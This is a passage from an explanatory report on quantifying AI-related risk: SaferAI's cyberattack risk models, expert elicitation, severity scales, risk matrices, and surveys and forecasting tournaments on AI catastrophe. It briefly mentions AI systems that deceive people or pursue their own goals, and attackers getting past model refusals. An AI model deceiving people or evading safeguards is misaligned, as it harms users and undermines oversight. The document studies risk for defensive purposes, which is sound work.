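| They lock the data and halt the business | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
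| Expected damage per year | $8 million | About $31 million |

Without AI, the groups make 100 attempts, of which 4% succeed. With the model, they make 160 attempts and 9.6% succeed, so the number of successful attacks rises from 4 to about 15.

The table also helps the developer choose between safeguards. If account bans kept each group to 5 attempts but the model still helped with the last two steps, the damage would be about $19 million. If the model refused to help with those steps but the groups still made 8 attempts, the damage would be about $13 million. Refusals would therefore prevent more damage than bans if both worked as intended.

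SaferAI's researchers build such a table in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies.
4. Choose evidence about AI models that bears on each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had models of different abilities.
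6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm, with its uncertainty.

The choice of scenarios already excludes many possibilities. SaferAI's cyber example had 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack. The researchers kept those that were realistic, had occurred before or seemed likely to change because of AI. They admit that this favours familiar kinds of attack, but consider the bias acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

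The assessors also had to decide how finely to divide each attack. Smaller steps show more clearly where AI helps, and each is easier to match with a test. But an expert judging whether criminals will get into a network can use records of how often they succeed by any route. If the assessors split that step into three particular routes, the estimate leaves out any route they didn't list.

The researchers rely mainly on benchmarks for evidence about AI, because benchmarks are inexpensive and work for many models. They look for ones that the best models have not yet mastered and that resemble the attack step being assessed, but the match is often poor. For example, a model's score on programming puzzles is weak evidence of whether it could help a criminal negotiate a ransom.

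### Asking experts for a range

SaferAI's researchers connect a benchmark to an attack by asking experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty, where "reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate, for example, how many attempts a year a criminal group would make with that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A developer can later test a new model and use the results to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

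The researchers collect the estimates using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate answers, learn what the others think, and answer again. Each expert first works alone and writes down reasons. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, with help from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Finally, each expert gives a revised estimate, and the researchers combine the revised estimates. The experts don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to follow whoever speaks most confidently.

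For each factor, the experts answer four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within your range?

The purpose is to reduce overconfidence, but the answers also show when a best guess differs from an average. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from one attack is $2 million, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $9 million. SaferAI's researchers represent quantities like this with a PERT distribution, a curve whose average is

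(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6 = (1 + 8 + 9) / 6 = $3 million

The average is higher than the best guess because the damage could exceed $2 million by much more than it could fall short. With $3 million instead of $2 million in the table, the yearly damage without AI would be $12 million instead of $8 million. (In practice, the researchers adjust the ends of the curve to fit the confidence that the expert reported.)

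SaferAI's researchers report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the kind of attack being modeled. They therefore also tried using a large language model in place of the experts. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists, asked it to make estimates as each one, and averaged the results.

### Combining the estimates

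SaferAI's researchers combine the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. The network can include the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, and the researchers add a CHOICE gate for cases where taking one route rules out another. For example, attackers might send data out through hidden internet traffic or have an employee carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both could expose them.

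The network's main advantage is that it can represent a shared cause. In the table, the last two steps without AI have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25. Suppose these are averages over two equally common kinds of group. Skilled groups succeed at the two steps with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35, and unskilled groups with 0.2 and 0.15. A group that has completed the earlier step is 75% likely to be skilled, so its chance of completing the last step is 0.30, not 0.25. The expected damage rises from $8 million to $9.6 million, although neither average has changed.

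SaferAI's researchers ask experts to assume that each previous step succeeded, which should capture this effect if the experts think it through. The method leaves out other connections. For example, it treats the number of attackers and their success rate as independent, although more criminals would probably attack if success became more likely.

The networks also assign no probability to routes missing from the diagram. Analysts normally add a "leak" term for such routes, but SaferAI's researchers set it to zero to keep their early models simple. A developer using the method could therefore underestimate the risk even if every number in the diagram were right.

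The researchers use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks a random value for each factor, giving more weight to values the experts consider plausible, and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats both steps thousands of times.

Suppose each of the four factors in the $8 million estimate has a 90% chance of lying between half and twice its central value. The number of groups, for example, would probably be between 10 and 40. Multiplying the four low values gives $0.5 million, and multiplying the four high values gives $128 million, but all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the damage is about $2 million to $32 million, and the average is about $11 million.

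The errors may not be independent, because an expert who overestimates AI will probably do so for every factor. This would widen the range. SaferAI's researchers account for this by taking all the values in each run from one expert, so each expert's estimate of attempts is paired with their own estimate of damage.

The result is a range for the average year, and individual years will vary. Even if the average were exactly 4 successful attacks a year, about one year in twenty would have 8 or more, causing at least $16 million in damage.

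### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from the redirection of invoice payments by amateurs to the theft of weapons designs by government agencies. They measured all the harm in dollars. They described the steps of each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

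Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while playing the roles of five imaginary specialists.

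The study used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for finding. It compared the risk without AI with the risk at two levels of AI ability. The first was that of the best models for which it had results in October 2025, and the second was that of a future model that could reliably solve even the hardest tasks selected.

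At the October 2025 level, AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for phishing by amateurs rose most, because models can already collect information about victims and write personalized emails. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated specialists argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues found another explanation. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, and this alone can lower an average. In the earlier example, a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $9 million gave an average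 of $3 million. If the language model kept the best guess but narrowed the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average would fall by a third, to $2 million, and AI would appear to have reduced the damage.

In the ransomware scenario, which allowed a direct comparison, the experts' and the language model's probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Because these differences multiplied, the experts' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as high as the language model's.

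The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because when criminals already succeed at a step 70% or 80% of the time, no estimate of AI's help can raise that rate much. Estimates of the number of attackers have no such upper limit. The gap between the human and model estimates of quantities matters more, because the language model produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues accept that those totals may be too low, but the human figures could equally be too high, and neither could be checked against a measured outcome.

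The experts' discussion shows why they disagreed. Some thought AI would bring in new attackers by removing the need for technical skill. Others replied that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang is trust, citing LockBit, a gang that asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. A developer can investigate that disagreement, for example by studying how gangs recruit, but couldn't learn about it from an average of the experts' estimates.

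Experts also make mistakes that a protocol doesn't prevent. One of the nine gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the original figure for attackers without it, which the expert may have overlooked. Some gave wide ranges when their views were far from the group's average, as a cautious person might, but others hardly adjusted theirs.

### How far to trust the results

SaferAI's researchers tested their review process by planting errors. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in one attack model, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the model to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the expert knew that some values might be false and there were only three errors. Two of the objections were also mild. When the researchers raised one probability from 70% to 90%, the expert called the estimates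 "a little high". A reviewer would probably miss smaller errors, which can produce a large error when several are multiplied together.

The researchers also checked whether the language model gave similar answers when they described an AI system's ability using different benchmarks. The two sets of estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. They were consistent, but the language model could have made the same mistake both times.

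Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which attacks defenders should prepare for first. Comparisons also need care because the apparent fall in espionage may come partly from the shape of the language model's ranges. The October 2025 results also describe an older generation of AI models.

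The study assumes that attackers can get around a model's safeguards, and it doesn't include improvements that defenders might make in response. Both choices raise its estimate of the damage. However, it probably underestimates rare disasters. If 999 attacks in a thousand cost $1 million each and the last costs $1 billion, the average is about $2 million, and half of it comes from a single attack. An expert thinking of ordinary attacks would estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

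The method is harder to apply to the regional blackout. Murray and colleagues included two attacks on electricity companies, one of which cuts off about a million customers, but the attackers in both have the resources of a leading state institution. They excluded attacks by amateurs on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. They also point out that a completely new kind of attack has no attackers and no attempts in the estimate without AI. Any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so the assessor would have to supply the number of attackers from judgment alone.

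### Scales for severity

Assessors can measure the harm from ransomware in dollars and the harm from a pandemic in deaths, but neither is a natural unit for unfair treatment or damage to an election. An assessor could use compensation awards to put a price on discrimination, but courts often base awards on lost earnings, so discriminating against a surgeon who applies for a job would count as more severe than discriminating against a cleaner who does.

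The alternative is a scale with a written description for each level. The invented scale below does this for two kinds of harm, using the criteria of scale, scope and reversibility from the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method:

| Level | Unfair rejection by a hiring tool | Interference with an election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few applicants wait longer, and the employer corrects the mistake within days | A false message reaches a few hundred voters, and officials correct it before polling day |
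| 2 | Dozens of applicants miss an interview but soon get another chance | Thousands of voters receive false instructions, but nearly all of them still vote |
| 3 | Hundreds of applicants lose an opportunity and never learn why | Many people in several districts fail to vote, and a court orders a new election |
| 4 | Members of one group cannot work in an occupation for years | The wrong candidate takes office, and no court can reverse the result |

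The retailer's 240 extra rejections would be at level 3. The descriptions make two assessors more likely to choose the same level, but the numbers only rank harms, so level 4 doesn't mean twice as bad as level 2. A level 3 harm in one column is also not necessarily as bad as a level 3 harm in the other. An assessor who treats them as equally bad is making a moral judgment and should say so.

A single severity level can hide a conflict between scale and scope. A tool might shut one person out of an occupation for life or delay a thousand people by a week. People will disagree about which is worse, so the assessor should record how many people are affected, how badly and for how long before choosing a level.

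### Scores and risk matrices

Many organisations rate both likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes basing these ratings on 64 observable factors. For example, instead of guessing how likely a biased decision is, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested the system for bias and whether there have been earlier incidents. As a rule of thumb, the rating starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each relevant factor. This leaves a record that an auditor can check and makes it harder for a team eager to launch its product to dismiss a risk on instinct. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better outcomes.

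The scores are still not quantities. Murphy and Matthews suggest this formula, with all three ratings from 1 to 5:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

A control with the top rating reduces the score to zero, even for a harm that could kill millions, and one with the lowest rating still reduces it by a fifth. Without controls, a near-certain nuisance rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact would score the same as a very unlikely catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The factors may be sound evidence, but multiplying their ratings produces a score more precise than that evidence supports.

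A risk matrix avoids the multiplication by placing each risk in a grid, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The grid can still put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company uses the bands below for losses over the next five years (all figures are invented):

| Risk | Probability | Likelihood band | Loss | Severity band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | Likely (10% or more) | $100 million | Major ($100 million to $10 billion) | $11 million |
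| B | 9% | Unlikely (1% to just under 10%) | $9 billion | Major ($100 million to $10 billion) | $810 million |

Risk A appears above risk B because it is in a higher likelihood band and the same severity band, yet A's expected loss is about 74 times smaller. The matrix reflects the 2-point difference in probability but not the 90-fold difference in loss. Narrower bands reduce the error, as do bands that each cover a factor of ten, like most of the likelihood bands in Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, but some similar risks will always fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

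The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can do worse than random ranking when the more probable risks are also the less severe ones. For example, a matrix might rate a risk "medium" if either its probability is above 50% or its loss is above $50 million, and "low" if neither is. A 60% chance of losing $15 million and a 15% chance of losing $60 million would both be medium, each with an expected loss of $9 million. A 35% chance of losing $40 million would be low, although its expected loss is $14 million.

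This pattern matters for AI because assessors often compare frequent, limited harms with rare, enormous ones. A matrix can still be useful for presenting risks in a meeting, as long as the estimates behind it remain visible and the company doesn't set its priorities by the colour of the cells.

### When words are better than numbers

Touzet and colleagues favour quantitative models but accept that numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. They describe a compromise in the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which scores dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on standard scales of likelihood and impact, then places them in a matrix. The matrix is reasonable for a national overview, where officials need to see many kinds of danger together, but it can misrank them in the ways just described.

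Words are better than numbers when an expert can't give a reason for choosing one number over another, or when no unit measures the harm. They can also save effort. If a programmer needs only an afternoon to stop the hiring tool from misreading dates, the employer should have the fix made without first estimating how many applicants it would help. A small firm can't convene nine experts for a month, and it would gain little from copying the format of SaferAI's method without the evidence behind it.

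SaferAI's researchers object that verbal estimates are hard to prove wrong. Almost any increase in cybercrime will seem to confirm a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase it, whereas if an assessor predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, something in the model needs correcting. Assessors can partly meet this objection by defining their terms, for example by stating that "unlikely" means a 1% to 10% chance over five years. But that definition is a numerical estimate, and it needs the same support as any other.

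For the danger that one hiring tool shuts people out of a whole occupation, the assessor may have no evidence to support any likelihood range. SaferAI's researchers do not claim that their method works for bias or labour-market effects. In the register, the assessor could rate the severity as level 4 and leave the likelihood as "not rated", giving as the reason that nobody knows how many employers use the same tool. The assessor could also name an event that would prompt a new assessment, such as one vendor supplying a third of the employers in the occupation.

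A risk without a likelihood estimate can't be placed in a matrix or scored, so it can easily drop out of a ranked list. The employer should list such risks separately and make a named person responsible for finding the missing evidence.

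## Estimating catastrophes that have never happened

No group has yet used an AI model to black out a region for weeks. This is evidence that the danger is small, but a short calculation shows that the evidence is weak.

### What an empty record proves

Suppose that catastrophes of some kind happen independently, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of ten years without one is then e^(−10r). At a rate of 0.3 a year, this chance is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. After ten years with no event, we can therefore exclude rates above about 0.3 a year at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of years observed.

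A rate of 0.3 a year means roughly one catastrophe every three years. An empty record can't exclude a rate that high, but it doesn't suggest that the true rate is near it. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe. The fault tree for the long blackout gave a risk of 3.7 per thousand a year. If that figure is right, the chance of a quiet decade is about 96%, and if the true risk is ten times smaller, the chance is 99.6%. An assessor who has seen a quiet decade has therefore learned almost nothing about which figure is correct.

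Even this weak limit depends on the rate staying constant. If models have been able to write good attack code for only one year, only that year counts, and the limit rises to three catastrophes a year.

Watching many users at once gives a longer record, but even a clean record can't rule out many incidents after a wider release. In the specimen register, the developer releases the network model to 500 customers first. If a year passes without a serious incident, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6% per customer per year. Suppose the developer then sells the model to 50,000 customers. As many as 300 serious incidents a year would still be consistent with the trial. If the developer chose the first 500 customers for their good reputations, the limit doesn't apply to criminals.

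A better approach, where it works, is to count smaller events and extrapolate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes how this works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe.

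An assessor could also estimate how often large cyberattacks will happen by extrapolating from smaller ones. If, hypothetically, ten attacks a year each cut off power to 10,000 people and one a year cuts off 100,000, the pattern suggests an attack on a million people every ten years and on ten million every century. The pattern may not hold, because an attack on ten million people may need a different method from an attack on 10,000, and power companies improve their defences after each attack. The extrapolation is still a reasonable first guess for blackouts. It can't be used for human extinction, because there is no such series to extend and nobody would be left to record an extinction.

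### A survey of 272 experts

When there are no past events to count or trends to extrapolate, assessors ask experts. The broadest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. Experts could revise their answers between rounds. Of the 272 people recruited from 37 countries, all with experience of AI risk, 214 completed every round.

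The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, rating only those they said they knew about. For each one, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. The rubric that defined the levels covered ten areas of harm, including these four:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption | At most minor violations |
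| 2. Minor | More serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to a city-wide power cut | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power | Global collapse of democracy |

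A regional blackout that killed 1,000 people would be severe on this scale, not catastrophic, unless it cost more than $100 billion.

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity:

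| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. With new safeguards, five still did (the other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment), and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

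An interval of 16.9 to 26.4% describes how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The risk itself could lie far outside that interval if the whole panel shares a mistake. The average can also hide disagreement. If six experts gave 2% and three gave 60%, the average would be about 21%. The real panel may not have been divided like this, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

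Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The description of "pragmatic mitigations" was brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

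### Do the 24 figures fit together?

One way to test such estimates is to combine them. If each of the 24 risks had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

The world would then have a 71% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards. Under business as usual, 18 risks with a 10% chance each and six with a 5% chance each would give 89%. Few people who study AI risk would defend either number. The 71% corresponds to a rate of about 0.25 catastrophes a year, and ten years without a catastrophe would not rule out even a rate that high.

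The independence assumption is wrong, and Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Some categories overlap. For example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Some risks also cause others, as competition can lead a company to release an unsafe model. If the 24 risks formed six independent groups, and the risks in each group always occurred together with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%.

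Shared uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely hard to manage. The expert gives each of the 24 risks a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, and no chance otherwise. Each risk then has a 5% chance overall of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 10%.

The estimates can be consistent with one another, but they aren't enough to calculate the total risk. Under pragmatic mitigations, the total could be as low as 12%, the highest single estimate, if the catastrophes overlapped completely. It could exceed 71% if they tended to occur separately. A government that wants to know the total has to ask experts for it directly.

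The financial threshold also affects what the figures mean. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because by existing estimates some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But the rubric, unlike California's law, doesn't require the loss to come from a single event. If AI-assisted crime cost $20 billion a year (an invented figure), it would reach the catastrophic level in five years. An expert could therefore give a high probability for "weapons and cyberattacks" while thinking mainly of fraud and ransomware.

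The thresholds are also uneven. If a government would spend $1 million to save one life (another invented figure), a million deaths would be as bad as a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas of harm, and that experts may have had different areas in mind. The 21.5% covers the deaths, the financial loss and eight other kinds of catastrophe together, and the experts gave no separate figure for deaths, so a headline such as "experts see a 21.5% chance that AI kills a million people" would be wrong.

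### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An earlier project used much stricter definitions and got much lower numbers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters. They made forecasts, explained them in writing, and earned money for persuading others. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years.

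The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was widest for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the chart.

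*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Practical problems may be part of the reason, since participants who later discussed the tournament online recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and working from hastily written notes. But the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the sources of their disagreement, and the gap remained. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broader views of how the world works. The tournament results had already suggested this, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war.

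The choice of participants could also explain part of the gap. In the same discussion, one reader pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusually open to thinking about extinction. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI.

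The wording of the question had an even larger effect. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Experts are probably less susceptible, because many have thought about the numbers before, but nobody in the discussion could point to a test of this. The same effect may help explain why none of the 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues fell below 5%. An expert who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 would have had to assign 0.01% to the catastrophic level.

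In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute analysed shorter-term forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups, especially superforecasters, had underestimated progress in AI. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others, so the record so far gives an assessor no good reason to prefer the 3% estimate to the 0.38% one. The underestimates of progress count somewhat against low risk estimates that depended on AI improving slowly, but not against those based on confidence that people would keep AI under control.

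Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. They attribute the difference from their own figures to the tournaments' stricter definitions. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent. The platform question they cite also sets the minimum at 1,000 deaths instead of a million.

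### Conditional forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasters can give more useful answers to a narrower question. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalist forecasters, about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist gave three estimates:

- 0.3% a year as the baseline;
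- 1.5% a year if large language models could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems;
- 0.4% a year if models were that capable but companies kept them proprietary and guarded against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen orders.

The second estimate is five times the first, and a risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years. The safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that the models add. Because each estimate has a stated condition, readers can change which one they use when conditions change. Most of the specialists had expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but tests the same year suggested that one model already had, so a reader could then switch from 0.3% to 1.5%.

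The numbers are still opinions, and they are conditional on a test score. Hong and colleagues later found no clear improvement when beginners used such models in a real laboratory. If the specialists assumed that a high score would carry over to laboratory work, 1.5% is too high. Researchers can investigate whether scores carry over within months, unlike a forecast for 2100.

### The case against using such probabilities

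Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) are too unreliable to guide public policy. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and they accept that companies may find them helpful.

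Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but extinction from AI has no comparable cases. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable model, as with asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which is the only option left for extinction from AI. The forecasting tournament's participants explained their reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider it mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

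A good track record hardly shows whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks, they argue. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

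This example makes the problem look harder than it has to be, because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, then by the rule of three, 1% is probably too high. So a test can, in principle, detect whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. The stronger objection is that a forecaster who does well on 300 ordinary rare events, such as bank failures and dam collapses, might not do well on AI.

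Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules can also raise estimates, because forecasters who are unsure do best by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible. Someone who considers 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 equally likely would report about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. This last effect isn't a bias, because calculating expected harm requires the mean, and the 1-in-10 possibility accounts for most of that harm.

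### The reply that every decision implies a probability

Defenders of forecasting answer that policymakers can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Suppose a regulator could delay the network model's release at a cost of $200 million, and the delay would halve the chance of a blackout costing $40 billion (invented figures, counting only money). The delay pays for itself if

0.5 × p × $40 billion > $200 million

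which means that p, the chance of the blackout without the delay, is above 1%. A regulator who judges only by expected cost and allows the release is acting as if p were below 1%, whether or not anyone has written that down. Writing it down lets other people challenge it.

The reply is correct, but it proves less than some of its supporters suggest. A decision that implies a probability below 1% is not evidence that the probability is that low. The regulator may also have reasons unrelated to probability, such as having no legal power to order a delay. And the argument doesn't make the average of a survey more accurate.

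A rough range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. If credible estimates of the blackout risk run from 0.1% to 5%, the regulator needs better evidence, because the delay is justified only if the risk is at least 1%. But if the delay cost only $10 million, it would pay for itself at any probability above 0.05%, which is below the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader added that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise. The second point is fair, because their claim is also a judgment of probability about events without precedent.

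Their argument is strongest against surveys that give governments only an average, which they think policymakers should ignore. They praise the Persuasion Tournament for publishing its reasoning, though they distrust its numbers. The study by Saeri and colleagues, which came out two years later, does fairly well by that standard because they released their data and many of the experts' explanations. Newspaper reports of the study's 21.5% figure may not include either.

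### What an estimate should report

A probability for an unprecedented harm is useful only if other people can tell what it refers to and how to dispute it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that many forecasters ignore, which is what their forecasts assume about precautions. Companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so a world with "no safety measures" is hard even to imagine. Forecasters therefore have to state which safeguards their estimates assume.

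For the network model, the developer could report the blackout risk as follows, using the earlier fault tree. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the estimate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and period | An attack leaves a region without power for weeks, within one year of release |
| Estimate | 3.7 per thousand, of which 1 per thousand would remain without the model |
| Range | 0.5 to 20 per thousand, the lowest and highest of six experts' separate estimates |
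| Reasoning | Four steps in a fault tree; the 20% chance that a group tries is judgment alone |
| Conditions | Attackers can get past the model's refusals; power companies keep their present defences |
| What would change it | 10 per thousand if the model can certainly write the attack code; 1 per thousand if it certainly can't; 1.9 per thousand if power companies halve the chance of a transformer shortage |

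The range shows how far the experts disagree, which an interval around their average would hide. Critics can use the entry on reasoning to find the number with the weakest support.

Readers can also use the last row to check the arithmetic. The developer gave a 30% chance that the model can write the code, so the estimates for the two possible answers, weighted by probability, should average to the present estimate: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. If the developer had written 10 and 5 instead, the average would be 6.5, and at least one of the figures would have to change.

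## Short and long time horizons

The developer of the network model reported a 0.37% chance of a long blackout within one year of release. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance over five years is about 1.8%. A company's board might accept the first figure and object to the second, even though both describe the same danger. Neither figure covers harms that take decades to build up.

### The periods in use

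The time horizon of an assessment is the period over which the assessor counts probability and harm. It is easy to confuse with the reporting interval, the time until the developer has to assess again. A developer could report every three months and never look more than three months ahead.

California's SB 53 and Anthropic's policy both set short intervals for reviewing or reporting on risk. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Short intervals help a developer notice changes, but they don't require it to consider harms that would first appear years later.

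Under the EU's Code (Samwald et al.), a developer reviews its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. In the review, the developer has to consider how it expects to build, sell and use its models over the next 12 months. A harm that grows a little each year could look minor in every review.

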